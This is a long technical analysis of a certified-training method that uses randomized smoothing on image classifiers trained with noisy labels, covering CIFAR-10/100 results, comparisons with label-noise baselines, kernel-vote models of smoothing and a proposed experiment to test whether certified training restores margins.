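Several of these rules are inexact, and their errors partly cancel. The factor 1 + r comes from a theorem about two correlated positions, but a 3 × 3 filter combines nine. If every pair of the nine had a correlation of 0.2 and the filter added the values, the variance would be 2.6 times that of independent values, so a factor of 1.2 would be much too small. The ReLU rule, by contrast, overestimates the variance. A Gaussian value with mean 0 and variance 1 has a variance of only 0.34 after ReLU, but the method keeps it at 1.

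Zhen and colleagues compared the propagated variance with the variance measured across 1,000 noisy copies. In an 18-layer network, the propagated variance was 5% too high at the first layer, 79% too high at layer 13 and 70% too high at layer 17. In a deeper network, it was more than five times the measured value at layer 33. If the variance of the final logit gap were too high by the same factors, the estimated radius would be too small by a factor of about 1.3 in the 18-layer network and 2.4 in the deeper one. Zhen and colleagues accept that the estimate is less meaningful in very deep networks. They also expect it to be less accurate when σ is large, because a network then needs more channels for its internal values to be close to Gaussian.

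It still works as a training target on moderately deep networks. With clean CIFAR-10 labels at σ = 0.25, the measured average certified radius was 0.518, compared with 0.416 for plain Gaussian augmentation and 0.556 for MACER, and training was about five times as fast as with MACER. At σ = 0.5, the gain over plain augmentation was much smaller, from 0.491 to 0.543, while MACER reached 0.726.

A more important limitation for label noise is that none of the covariance rules in the table depends on the image. The final covariance therefore depends only on σ and the weights, and s is the same for every image with the same top two classes. An image affects its own estimated radius only through its mean logits. Maximising this radius amounts to maximising a logit margin corrected for scale, much like the normalised margins of Bartlett and colleagues. If a memorised label makes the network unusually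 steep around one image, s does not rise for that image, so the estimate can miss the nearby boundary.

### What the loss does to a mislabelled image

The full loss has the same two parts as MACER's: the cross-entropy for the given label, computed from the mean logits, plus λ · max(0, Γ − R), where Γ is the target radius. The effect is straightforward for correctly labelled images, but for mislabelled ones it depends on which class R refers to. In Zhen and colleagues' paper, one equation defines this class as the one with the highest mean logit, while the text around the theorem and the appendix on the loss call it the true label. During training on noisy labels, "true label" can only mean the given label, because the algorithm has no access to any other.

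They write the radius term for the case in which the given label and the top class coincide, so the most natural reading is that they use the MACER condition, which applies the term only to images that the network already classifies according to their given labels. For an airplane labelled "automobile", only the cross-entropy acts while the network still predicts "airplane", and it pulls the prediction towards "automobile". Once the network has fitted the wrong label, the radius term starts to enlarge the "automobile" region around the image. With the numbers of the last example and the two classes exchanged, the radius is 0.75. At λ = 4 and Γ = 2, the penalty is 4 × (2 − 0.75) = 5, and training lowers it by moving the boundary further into the airplanes.

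So the radius term never opposes an image's own wrong label, and any benefit has to come from other images. Take a group of airplane images so alike that the network gives them all the same logits, and suppose pair flipping has labelled 45% of them "automobile". Training with cross-entropy alone leads to a logit gap of 0.20 in favour of "airplane". If "airplane" has the higher logit when the radius term starts, the term applies only to the 55% of images with correct labels, where it always pushes the gap wider. With σ = 0.5, s fixed at 2, λ = 4 and Γ = 2, the gap grows to 8, where the radius reaches its target. This far more than restores the logit margin lost to the wrong labels.

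The same mechanism can make an error permanent. If "automobile" is ahead when the term starts, only the 45% with wrong labels receive it, and the gap settles at 2.2 in favour of "automobile". Cross-entropy alone would have corrected the mistake. The outcome also depends on how one reads the definition:

| Images that receive the radius term | Final gap if "airplane" leads at the start | Final gap if "automobile" leads at the start |
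|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy alone) | 0.20 for "airplane" | 0.20 for "airplane" |
| Those whose given label is the top class, as in MACER | 8.0 for "airplane" | 2.2 for "automobile" |
| All, with R computed for the given label | 0.62 for "airplane" | 0.62 for "airplane" |
| All, with R computed for the top class | 8.0 for "airplane" | 8.0 for "automobile" |

If R always refers to the given label, it is negative for an image the network has not fitted, and the penalty pushes the network further towards memorising wrong labels. The majority still wins, but by a small margin. If R always refers to the top class, the term does not depend on the labels and strengthens whatever the network already predicts.

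These figures hold the noise sensitivity fixed and treat many images as one, so they indicate the direction of each effect but not its likely size in practice. With the weight λ at 0.5, the value Zhen and colleagues used on ImageNet, the MACER condition would raise the gap from 0.20 to only 0.48. The dependence on the starting point is a serious problem for the hypothesis at a noise rate of 45%, because a network that has already fitted the chance majorities of wrong labels in small groups of similar images would keep those errors, with larger margins.

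A wider logit gap also does not necessarily improve accuracy. In the group where "airplane" was ahead, the network predicted the right class before and after the gap grew from 0.20 to 8. The radius term helps accuracy only if larger margins on correctly fitted images also stop the network from memorising the wrong labels of images it can tell apart.

### The recipe for noisy labels

For noisy labels, Zhen and colleagues add a step that is separate from the margin hypothesis. They first train on all the labels as if they were clean. After 60 epochs (passes through the training data), they continue training without the classification loss for the 10% of the data with the largest certified radii. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, starts at 0.01 and falls at epochs 30, 60 and 90.

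They do not state when the radius term starts in these runs. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, they kept λ at zero for the first 100 epochs and then set it to 4. If they did the same here, the radii used to select the 10% come from a network trained only on cross-entropy up to that point.

Nor do they explain the purpose of the step, which is the reverse of the usual filtering. A filter removes labels that look wrong, whereas this step removes the classification loss from the images on which the network is most secure. Its effect depends on which images those are. Pair flipping at 45% gives CIFAR-10 22,500 wrong labels among 50,000, and the step takes 5,000 images out of the classification loss:

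- If all 5,000 have correct labels, exactly half of the remaining 45,000 labels are wrong, and the correct labels have lost their majority.
- If they are a random mixture, 45% of the remaining labels are wrong, as before.
- If all 5,000 have wrong labels, 39% of the remaining labels are wrong.

If the ranking includes only images that the network classifies according to their given labels, those with large radii are more likely to be correctly labelled. Theunissen and colleagues found smaller input margins for memorised wrong labels than for correct ones, which supports this. Removing the images with large radii would then leave a larger share of wrong labels among the rest. It could still help, because the network would no longer be trained to become ever more confident about easy images, but it would not filter out wrong labels.

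The method makes more sense if it ranks images by the radius of the top class, whatever the given label. The 5,000 images would then be those that show their class most clearly, and many of them would have wrong labels that the network has not yet fitted. Removing their classification loss would stop training the network to classify clear images of airplanes as "automobile", while the radius term, if it also ignored the labels, would preserve the correct prediction. This could prevent some memorisation, but it would protect only a tenth of the training set if the network ranked the images only once.

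Under either reading, the step could change the test accuracy without making any boundary smoother. Attributing the recipe's accuracy to the radius term would require two more runs, one with λ at zero throughout and one with the radius term but without removing any classification loss.

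## How well did certified training do, and were the margins measured?

Zhen and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with pair flipping at 45%. On CIFAR-10 their network classified 80.8% of the test images correctly, the second-best result among seven methods. On CIFAR-100 it reached 34.6%, level with Co-teaching and far behind the best method. They did not report certified radii for either network, so the experiment cannot show whether certified training restored any margins. The accuracies are also hard to interpret, because the figures for the other six methods appear to come from earlier papers that used different networks and, in one case, much milder label noise.

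### The reported accuracies

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, so each class has only 500 training images. These are the test accuracies as Zhen and colleagues printed them:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| S-model | 48.2% | 21.8% |
| Decoupling | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Bootstrap | 50.1% | 32.1% |
| MentorNet | 58.1% | 31.6% |
| Co-teaching | 72.6% | 34.8% |
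| Certified training | 80.8% | 34.6% |
| Truncated loss | 82.8% | 47.7% |

S-model adds a layer to the network to estimate the transition matrix. Decoupling trains two networks, but only on the images they classify differently. Bootstrap replaces each label with a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction, and MentorNet uses a second network to filter out suspicious labels.

Co-teaching, the method of Han and colleagues, trains two networks with the same architecture and different starting weights. For each batch of 128 images, it works as follows:

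1. Each network computes its loss on every image in the batch.
2. Each network selects the images with the smallest losses.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the images that the other one selected.

The networks keep every image at first, then discard a growing share over the first ten epochs until that share reaches the noise rate. At 45% noise, each network ends up selecting about 70 images per batch. The selection works because networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a small loss early in training is a sign of a correct label. Exchanging selections keeps a network from training on its own mistaken ones. Han and colleagues assume that the noise rate is known, an assumption certified training does not need.

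The truncated loss needs only one network. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) starts from the problem that training with cross-entropy concentrates on the labels to which the network gives the lowest probability, many of which are wrong. If p is the probability that the network gives to an image's label, the cross-entropy is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the network's weights contains the factor 1/p. This factor is 100 when p = 0.01 but only 1.1 when p = 0.9.

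Zhang and Sabuncu replaced −ln p with (1 − p^q)/q. When q is close to 0, this is almost the same as cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p, which gives every image the same factor. At their usual setting of q = 0.7, the factor is 4.0 for p = 0.01 and 1.03 for p = 0.9. The truncated version makes the loss constant whenever p is at most 0.5, so those images don't affect the weights. Almost every image has a p below 0.5 early in training, so they trained on all the CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs before discarding any. They then repeated the selection every ten epochs.

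### Where the other figures come from

The truncated loss was not tested on the same label noise as certified training. Its spreads in Zhen and colleagues' tables, 0.67 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100, are identical to those Zhang and Sabuncu report at a noise rate of 40%, and so is its CIFAR-100 accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu report an accuracy of 82.28%, so Zhen and colleagues' 82.8% looks like a copying error for 82.3%.

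For that CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu relabelled 40% of trucks as automobiles, 40% of birds as airplanes, 40% of deer as horses, 40% of cats as dogs and 40% of dogs as cats. The other five classes kept their correct labels, so only 20% of all labels were wrong. Ordinary training with cross-entropy reached 80.1% under this noise, whereas Han and colleagues measured 49.5% for ordinary training under pair flipping at 45%. The small lead of the truncated loss over certified training on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that the truncated loss is the better method.

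On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu did use pair flipping, but they flipped 40% of the labels rather than 45%. This also makes the task easier, since correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 3 to 2 at 40% and by only 11 to 9 at 45%. The difference probably explains some of the 13-point gap. Yet ordinary training reached 42.7% accuracy in their experiment, eight points more than certified training achieved with 45% of labels flipped.

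The other five methods were tested with pair flipping at 45%, but in a different network. Their averages and spreads on both data sets match those Han and colleagues reported for a nine-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, trained for 200 epochs. Zhen and colleagues used a modified 18-layer network without batch normalisation for clean CIFAR-10 labels, and they name no other network for noisy labels. They also left out Han and colleagues' results for ordinary training, which are the most useful for judging a new method. Certified training scored 31 points higher than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (80.8% against 49.5%), but less than 3 points higher on CIFAR-100 (34.6% against 32.0%).

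Differences in set-up can change accuracy by a similar amount. A 34-layer network trained with Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, without truncation, reached 87.1% on CIFAR-10 under 40% symmetric noise, measured at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. In another of their experiments with 40% noise, the same loss gave only 64.8%. There they used a shallow network, did not augment the images, and measured accuracy at the last epoch, long after the network had begun to overfit.

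The learning rate schedule also affects accuracy. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise. With one of their losses, accuracy was 42.0% when the learning rate fell gradually and 65.0% when it stayed constant until the last 5% of training.

A method's settings can also have a large effect. When Han and colleagues set Co-teaching to discard 56% of each batch instead of 45%, its accuracy on MNIST under pair flipping rose from 87.6% to 97.9%.

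Certified training's eight-point lead over Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 could therefore be due entirely to a difference in the network, the learning rate or the choice of settings. One such difference is less likely to explain its 31-point lead over ordinary training, although several together could.

### What the 80.8% can support

The CIFAR-10 result is evidence that most wrong labels did not cause errors on the test images. Under pair flipping at 45%, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would be right about 55% of the time, even if that image always showed the same class as the test image. The network's accuracy was 80.8%, which means it largely followed the majority label among similar images.

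The radius term could be the cause, but Zhen and colleagues also removed the classification loss from a tenth of the data, and they did not test either change alone. With clean labels on Places365, raising the radius term's weight λ from 0 to 0.5 improved accuracy from 43% to 47% and the average certified radius from 0.484 to 0.565, while raising it further to 1.0 lowered both. Repeating this test with noisy labels would have shown whether the radius term was responsible.

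Another possible cause is the length of training. In Han and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, ordinary training first reached high test accuracy, then lost much of it as the network fitted the wrong labels. Using a low learning rate or stopping early can preserve much of that accuracy without enlarging any margin. Zhen and colleagues do not state when training ended in the noisy-label runs, or how many of the wrong labels the network had fitted by then.

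Their results with clean labels make the figure more puzzling. The smoothed classifier they trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels was right on 80% of the test images at σ = 0.25 and on 58% at σ = 0.5. A direct comparison would suggest that relabelling 45% of the training images did no harm, but the two experiments may have measured accuracy differently. The clean-label accuracy is based on votes over noisy copies of each image, whereas the accuracy after training on wrong labels may come from a single pass over the unaltered images, which are easier to classify. Zhen and colleagues also do not give σ for the noisy-label runs, so readers cannot tell which clean result is the right comparison.

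Zhen and colleagues report a spread of 0.02 percentage points, or two test images, and write that their model "stays stable over different epochs". This spread covers the last ten epochs, when the learning rate was probably so low that the weights hardly changed, so it does not show how much the result would vary with new starting weights and a new random choice of wrong labels. Random sampling of 10,000 test images alone gives an accuracy near 80% a standard error of about 0.4 points, twenty times the reported spread. Han and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, as did Zhang and Sabuncu, but Zhen and colleagues do not give a number of runs.

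On CIFAR-100, certified training and Co-teaching are effectively tied, with a difference of 0.2 points, or 20 test images. Small classes may explain part of the drop, because chance majorities of wrong labels are more common in small groups of similar images. Under pair flipping at 45%, they occur in about 20% of groups of 50 images but in about 41% of groups of 5. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so its groups are probably smaller, and any method that relies on local majorities will make more errors. This weakens the case for certified training, because one would most expect wrong labels in a large data set with many classes.

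All this evidence also comes from one type of label noise at one rate. Symmetric noise would be a useful contrast because correct labels keep a large majority even in small groups, so a network trained with a good margin-based method should lose little accuracy. Tests on human labelling errors would be a better guide to practical value.

### Comparison with current methods

The crowdsourced labels of Wei and colleagues, known as CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, are now standard benchmarks for human label noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared six loss functions on them, three of their own and three from earlier work, with three runs each:

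| Training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy of the six losses |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9% | 89.2–90.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, a single worker | 17–18% | 87.6–89.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.2–81.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | about 40% | 54.3–59.4% |

These losses rely on a symmetry condition. A loss is symmetric if, for any output of the network, adding up the losses for all C possible labels gives the same total. Suppose that each training label has a probability u of being redrawn at random from all C classes. The average loss on the noisy labels is then

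(1 − u) × (average loss on the true labels) + (u/C) × (average total over all labels).

If the loss is symmetric, the last term is constant, so the same classifier minimises the loss on both noisy and true labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because the total grows without limit as the network becomes more confident. For noise that depends on the class, such as pair flipping, the guarantee needs further assumptions, including that some classifier has zero loss on the true labels.

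The best loss in every row of the table is a weighted combination of two symmetric losses. One is linear in the logits and keeps training the network on images it already classifies as labelled. The other is 1 − p, which has little effect on images whose labels the network gives low probability.

Certified training's 80.8% is close to the best result for the CIFAR-10N labels with a 40% error rate, which suggests a strong method, although the comparison is loose. Human labelling errors fall mostly on unusual images, unlike those from pair flipping, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues' network had only eight layers.

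Their results with artificial noise are a little closer to Zhen and colleagues' experiment. With the same five-class relabelling on CIFAR-10 that Zhang and Sabuncu used, ten losses reached between 58.7% and 78.6%. At face value, certified training did better than all ten, despite having more than twice as many wrong labels. A result this good from a single experiment needs replication in a shared set-up, especially since the CIFAR-100 result points the other way. On CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, the best loss reached 45.5% with a gradually falling learning rate and 65.0% with the later drop, while certified training reached 34.6% with 45% noise.

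In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method that ignores the possibility of wrong labels. They took features from a network that had learned from images without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on them. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on the CIFAR-N challenge, which uses the same crowdsourced labels. Wrong labels cannot distort features learned without labels, and a linear classifier usually has too few weights to memorise many errors.

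They support this approach with a theory based on relative signal strength. To calculate it for an image, they divide the most common label's lead over each other label in the noisy data by the corresponding lead in clean data, and take the smallest ratio. With clean labels, a clear image of an airplane is labelled "airplane" with probability 1, so that label's lead is 1. Pair flipping at 45% reduces the lead to 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the relative signal strength is 0.10. With symmetric noise at 40%, it is about 0.56.

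Suppose the strength exceeds κ for all but a share ε of images. Zhu and colleagues show that the classifier in a given family that best fits n noisy labels has an expected error above the lowest possible error of at most about

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

apart from constants and logarithms. V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The result assumes that the family includes the best possible predictor of the noisy labels. To keep the second term as small as it would be at κ = 1, one needs about 100 times as many examples under pair flipping at 45%, but only about 3 times as many under symmetric noise at 40%.

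Zhu and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better than this across all problems with the same signal strength. A method that does better on photographs must therefore use some special structure in them. Certified training assumes that the correct boundary stays well away from the training images. Pretrained features instead rely on the similarity of images of the same class, which a network can learn before it sees any label. A linear classifier on such features is therefore a hard baseline for certified training to beat, since it can avoid memorisation without any term that enlarges the margins.

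### High accuracy does not imply large radii

Test accuracy only weakly limits certified radii. At σ = 0.25, a radius certified from the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image can't exceed about 0.95. If Zhen and colleagues used that σ and the smoothed classifier was right on 80.8% of the test images, its average certified radius could have been anywhere from nearly 0 to 0.77.

Accuracy and certified radii can move in opposite directions. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, describe a basic trade-off in which making a smoothed classifier more robust at one input can reduce its accuracy at others. Their training method therefore varies the emphasis on robustness for each image according to how often the network classifies noisy copies of it correctly.

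*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) shows the trade-off across whole test sets. The network trains on images that an attack has altered by up to a set distance, which the experiments varied from 0.25 to 2.0. As this distance increased, fewer test images had a correct prediction with at least a small certified radius, but more had one with a large radius.

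Zhen and colleagues' own results with clean labels follow a similar pattern. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the table gives the share of test images that each smoothed classifier got right with a radius larger than the stated value:

| Radius larger than | Gaussian augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 27% |
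| 1.25 | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 8% |
| 1.75 | 4% | 1% |

Certified training has a higher average certified radius than Gaussian augmentation, 0.543 against 0.491, even though it classifies fewer images correctly. Dividing each average by the method's accuracy gives a mean radius for correct predictions of about 0.94 for certified training and 0.76 for Gaussian augmentation. Certified training does better at mid-range radii but has fewer images with very large radii. The average certified radius alone does not show the lower accuracy or how the radii are distributed.

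Label noise makes the average even harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier trained on clean labels is right on 80% of test images and the mean radius of its correct predictions is 0.6, so its average certified radius is 0.48. If wrong labels lower its accuracy to 60% but leave that mean radius unchanged, the average falls to 0.36. A reader who sees only the two averages could conclude that the margins shrank by a quarter.

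Reporting accuracy and the mean radius separately does not fully solve the problem, because the mean radius can cover different images for each network. Suppose a network trained on clean labels classifies four images correctly, with radii of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. A network trained on noisy labels classifies only the first two correctly, both with a radius of 0.8. The second network has a higher mean radius for its correct predictions (0.8 against 0.55), even though it does worse on every image. A fair comparison must therefore compare the two networks' results on the same images.

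### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

A direct test would train four networks, using ordinary and certified training on both clean and noisy labels. All four would need the same architecture, number of epochs and learning rates. They would also need the same σ, because it limits the possible radii. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls if the Gaussian noise in training does not match the noise in the votes, particularly if the training noise is weaker. "Ordinary" training should therefore mean Gaussian augmentation without a radius term.

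The important quantity is how much radius the wrong labels cost under each kind of training. Certified training normally enlarges radii with clean labels too, so a larger radius after training on noisy labels does not by itself mean that it has undone any damage. These invented mean radii, measured on the same test images in all four networks, show the difference:

| Training | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Cost of wrong labels |
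|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Certified, if it only enlarges radii in general | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Certified, if it also protects against wrong labels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, wrong labels reduce the margin by as much under certified training as under ordinary training. Certified training with noisy labels still almost reaches the 0.50 of ordinary training with clean labels, which could easily be mistaken for a restored margin. Only the last row would support Zhen and colleagues' hypothesis.

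Mean radii should be reported with the full distributions, since two distributions can cross. One could also give each test image a signed radius, which is positive if the prediction is correct, negative if it is wrong, and zero if the network abstains. The change in signed radius between two networks would then include images that one of them gets wrong. One could separately compare radii on the images that all four networks classify correctly, so that differences in accuracy don't affect the result, although these will mostly be easy images.

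Pair flipping at 45% also leaves only 27,500 correct labels in CIFAR-10, and a network trained on so few images might have smaller radii even without any wrong labels. Training another pair of networks on only those 27,500 images would separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having less data.

The step that removes the classification loss from a tenth of the images should be a separate factor, so that its effect is not mistaken for the radius term's. Each combination needs several runs, each with a new choice of wrong labels. The experimenters should choose λ, the target radius and the final epoch using held-out images with noisy labels, as Zhang and Sabuncu did for their final epoch, because a practitioner with noisy data may have no clean labels to tune on.

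Finally, the experiment should count how many wrong training labels each network has fitted. If certified training keeps the radii of test images from shrinking and the network also fits fewer wrong labels, the training has probably reduced memorisation. If the radii recover but the network still fits nearly all the wrong labels, the training has moved the boundaries away from typical images without stopping memorisation, and accuracy may not improve.

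## Does smoothing by itself cancel the effect of wrong labels?

A smoothed classifier labels an image by a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of it. Even without a radius term in the loss, this vote cancels the effect of an isolated wrong label if the label changes the base classifier's predictions only in a tiny region around the mislabelled image, because hardly any noisy copies land that close to the original.

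Gaussian augmentation removes much of this protection because it trains the base classifier to give the wrong label to noisy copies of the mislabelled image. The classifier's predictions on similar noisy copies are later counted as the votes. The correct label can still win, depending on σ, the distances to other training images, and how closely the network fits its training data.

### The best fit to noisy copies is a weighted vote

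Suppose a network could represent any function and trained on an endless supply of noisy copies. A noisy input x might have come from any of the training images. An image xᵢ produces x with a relative frequency of

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's outputs match the frequencies of the labels, so the best possible network gives each training image this weight, adds up the weights for each label, and returns the label with the largest total. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule, a kernel vote, to model a classifier trained on noisy images.

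The weights fall quickly with distance. At σ = 0.5, a training image at distance 1 from x has a weight of 0.14, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.0003. For an unaltered image, the kernel vote is therefore usually close to the label of the nearest training image.

### One wrong label and one correct neighbour

If we consider only an airplane z labelled "automobile" and a correctly labelled airplane at distance r from it, the two images have equal weight at every point equidistant from them. The decision boundary is therefore the flat surface halfway between them, whatever the value of σ.

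A noisy copy of z crosses this boundary only if the noise moves it more than r/2 towards the other airplane. The noise in any single direction has standard deviation σ, so the base classifier returns "automobile" for a share Φ(r/(2σ)) of the copies. The smoothing theorem then gives the wrong label a certified radius of

σ Φ⁻¹(Φ(r/(2σ))) = r/2.

With r = 2 and σ = 0.5, the wrong label gets 97.7% of the votes and a certified radius of 1.0. Doubling σ lowers its share of the votes to 84.1% but leaves the radius at 1.0. This agrees with a proof by Cohen and colleagues that smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier and that its certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

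The correctly labelled airplane also has a radius of 1.0, because the wrong label has put a boundary halfway between the two images and smoothing does not move it back.

### More correct neighbours

Now put k correctly labelled airplanes at distance r from z, all in practically the same place. Their combined weight pushes the boundary towards z, and the radius of the wrong label shrinks to

r/2 − (σ²/r) ln k.

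The correct label wins at z once σ exceeds r/√(2 ln k). For r = 2, the numbers are:

| Correct neighbours | Radius of the wrong label at σ = 0.5 | σ above which the correct label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

At σ = 0.5, it takes almost 3,000 correct neighbours at distance r = 2 to outweigh a single wrong label, because the number required grows exponentially with (r/σ)².

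Far fewer neighbours are enough if they lie in different directions from z. A noisy copy of z has a 2.3% chance of crossing the surface halfway to any given neighbour, beyond which that neighbour alone outweighs z. If 31 neighbours lie at right angles to one another as seen from z, these chances are independent, and a copy avoids all 31 surfaces with probability 0.977³¹, or 49%. More than half of the copies therefore cross at least one surface, and the smoothed classifier returns "airplane". The vote thus corrects an error by the base classifier, which still returns "automobile" for the unaltered image because the 31 neighbours have a combined weight there of only 0.01, against 1 for z.

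Gao and colleagues prove a more general result about the base classifier. For any training set of at least three images, there is a threshold for σ below which the kernel vote can reproduce every possible labelling. Above that threshold, it cannot reproduce at least one labelling, because the neighbours of some image would outvote its label if it differed from all the others. In their example, with nine points in a plane and noise spread evenly over a disc, the vote keeps a single differing label when the disc's radius is 1/8, but three neighbours outvote it when the radius is 2.

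The threshold depends on the most crowded image in the training set. A few near-duplicates can make the threshold very low, so a σ above it may still leave nearly all wrong labels in place.

### How far apart are the training images?

One can also calculate when a wrong label survives smoothing, whatever the directions of the other images. Suppose every other training image is at least r from z. Each one then takes the lead over z on at most a share Φ(−r/(2σ)) of the noisy copies. Images that do not take the lead individually may still do so together, but allowing for this at most doubles the total. With n other images, the wrong label therefore loses at most a share 2nΦ(−r/(2σ)) of the votes.

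For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this is about a third of the votes at r = 9σ. Under a perfect fit, a mislabelled image more than 9σ from every other image thus keeps its wrong label after smoothing. The table translates this distance into an average difference between two images, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| σ | Distance of 9σ | Typical difference per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
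| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.16 |

Two CIFAR-10 images picked at random are much further apart than this. Gao and colleagues list a standard deviation of about 0.20 for the pixel values in each colour, which implies a typical difference of 0.28 per value and a distance of about 16 between images. Nearest neighbours are closer, but at σ = 0.5 a neighbour must match the mislabelled photograph to within about 8% of the brightness range to matter. Plain images, such as airplanes against a clear sky, may have neighbours that close, but photographs with detailed backgrounds probably don't unless the dataset contains near-duplicates of them.

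Ordinary data augmentation hardly changes this. Mirroring each image and shifting it by up to four pixels turns 50,000 training images into about 8 million but raises the safe distance only from 9σ to about 11σ.

A larger σ would include more neighbours but greatly reduce accuracy. Jeong and colleagues report a smoothed accuracy of 76.6% at σ = 0.25, 65.7% at σ = 0.5 and 47.1% at σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10 with clean labels and plain Gaussian augmentation.

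The neighbours that outvote a wrong label do not necessarily have the right one either. Distance separates the CIFAR-10 classes poorly, so a vote that reaches far enough to overrule wrong labels may include many images of other classes and overrule correct labels too.

Pair flipping at 45% adds another difficulty, because many of an airplane's neighbours are also labelled "automobile". Pooling more images helps. If 500 airplanes have equal weight, "automobile" labels outnumber "airplane" labels only about 1% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for 20 airplanes. But to pool 500 airplanes without including other classes, the network needs a better measure of similarity than distance between pixel values.

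Any protection at the usual values of σ must therefore come mostly from real networks failing to match the kernel vote. Zhen and colleagues' network must have failed to match it, because copying the nearest labels could not have given 80.8% accuracy under 45% pair flipping.

### When training noise erases a small region

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, asked when training on noisy images makes a smoothed classifier more accurate. They considered two classes and assumed that the network learns the best possible predictor for the noisy data. Their answer depends on the interference distance, their term for the distance between separate regions of the same class. They constructed distributions with large interference distances for which any training noise increases the error, and others with small interference distances for which some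 training noise reduces it.

Their simplest example of a benefit is one-dimensional. Two strips of class 1 are separated by a narrow gap of class 0, and everything outside the strips is also class 0. If the network trains without noise, the vote can include so much class 0 from the gap and the outside that the smoothed classifier returns class 0 everywhere. Suppose instead that training adds noise spread evenly over an interval of width α. If the gap is narrower than α/2, more than half of the interval around any point in the gap is class 1, so the base classifier learns to label the gap class 1. The later vote then includes enough class 1 that the smoothed classifier returns class 1 across both strips and is wrong only in the gap.

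An isolated wrong label resembles this gap, so training noise can erase its effect in the same way if the affected region is small enough. But the gap does belong to class 0, so erasing it is an error, although a worthwhile one. Training noise has the same effect on a rare but correctly labelled image as on a mislabelled one.

The analogy is weaker for a finite training set. Pal and Sulam derive the best predictor by averaging the class probabilities around a point, weighted by the noise distribution. This leaves out the density of the images, so it is exact only where images are equally common throughout the area the noise covers. Training images are isolated points. In the kernel vote, a wrong label determines the prediction up to halfway to the next image, so the "gap" is as wide as the spacing of the data and may be too wide for smoothing to erase.

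Pal and Sulam also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the usual labels, varying the training noise and the voting noise separately from 0 to 1. At every level of voting noise, adding some training noise improved accuracy. They take this as a sign that real images have small interference distances, though they have no efficient way to measure the distance on real data. The best level of training noise did not always equal the level of voting noise.

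This freedom could make wrong labels easier to overrule. In the earlier example with neighbours at right angles, 31 correct neighbours at distance 2 were enough to overrule a wrong label when σ was 0.5 in both training and voting. If only the voting noise rises to 1.0, five are enough, because a noisy copy then has a 16% chance of crossing each halfway surface. However, Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the training noise is weaker than the voting noise.

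### Can networks fit random labels under noise?

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what real networks fit. They gave every MNIST image, in both the training and test sets, a random digit as its label, then trained a small convolutional network for 200 epochs at several levels of Gaussian noise. They repeated the experiment 30 times with new labels. Test accuracy was always around 10%, because the labels were random.

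The network fitted all the training labels in every run without noise. Adding noise kept its training loss higher, and its training accuracy fell steadily as σ rose. Voting over noisy copies lowered training accuracy further, so the vote corrects for some random labels that the base classifier has fitted, in addition to those that augmentation kept it from fitting.

Noise makes memorisation hard, plausibly because the network trains on a fresh noisy copy of each image in every epoch, so memorising individual copies does not help. At σ = 0.5, two noisy copies of the same CIFAR-10 image are about 39 units apart, more than twice the typical distance between two different images. To fit a wrong label, the network has to recognise one particular photograph beneath heavy noise and tell it apart from similar ones. The kernel vote does this perfectly by comparing the input with every training image.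 A network would have to learn something equivalent for each mislabelled image, from only one noisy copy per epoch.

The experiment does not show whether this difficulty caused the fall in training accuracy. Some MNIST images of the same digit are very similar, so even a perfect fit might overrule some of the random labels. Computing the kernel vote's training accuracy on the same images would distinguish the two causes. If the kernel vote still fits nearly all the labels at a noise level where the network does not, the network or its training is the limiting factor.

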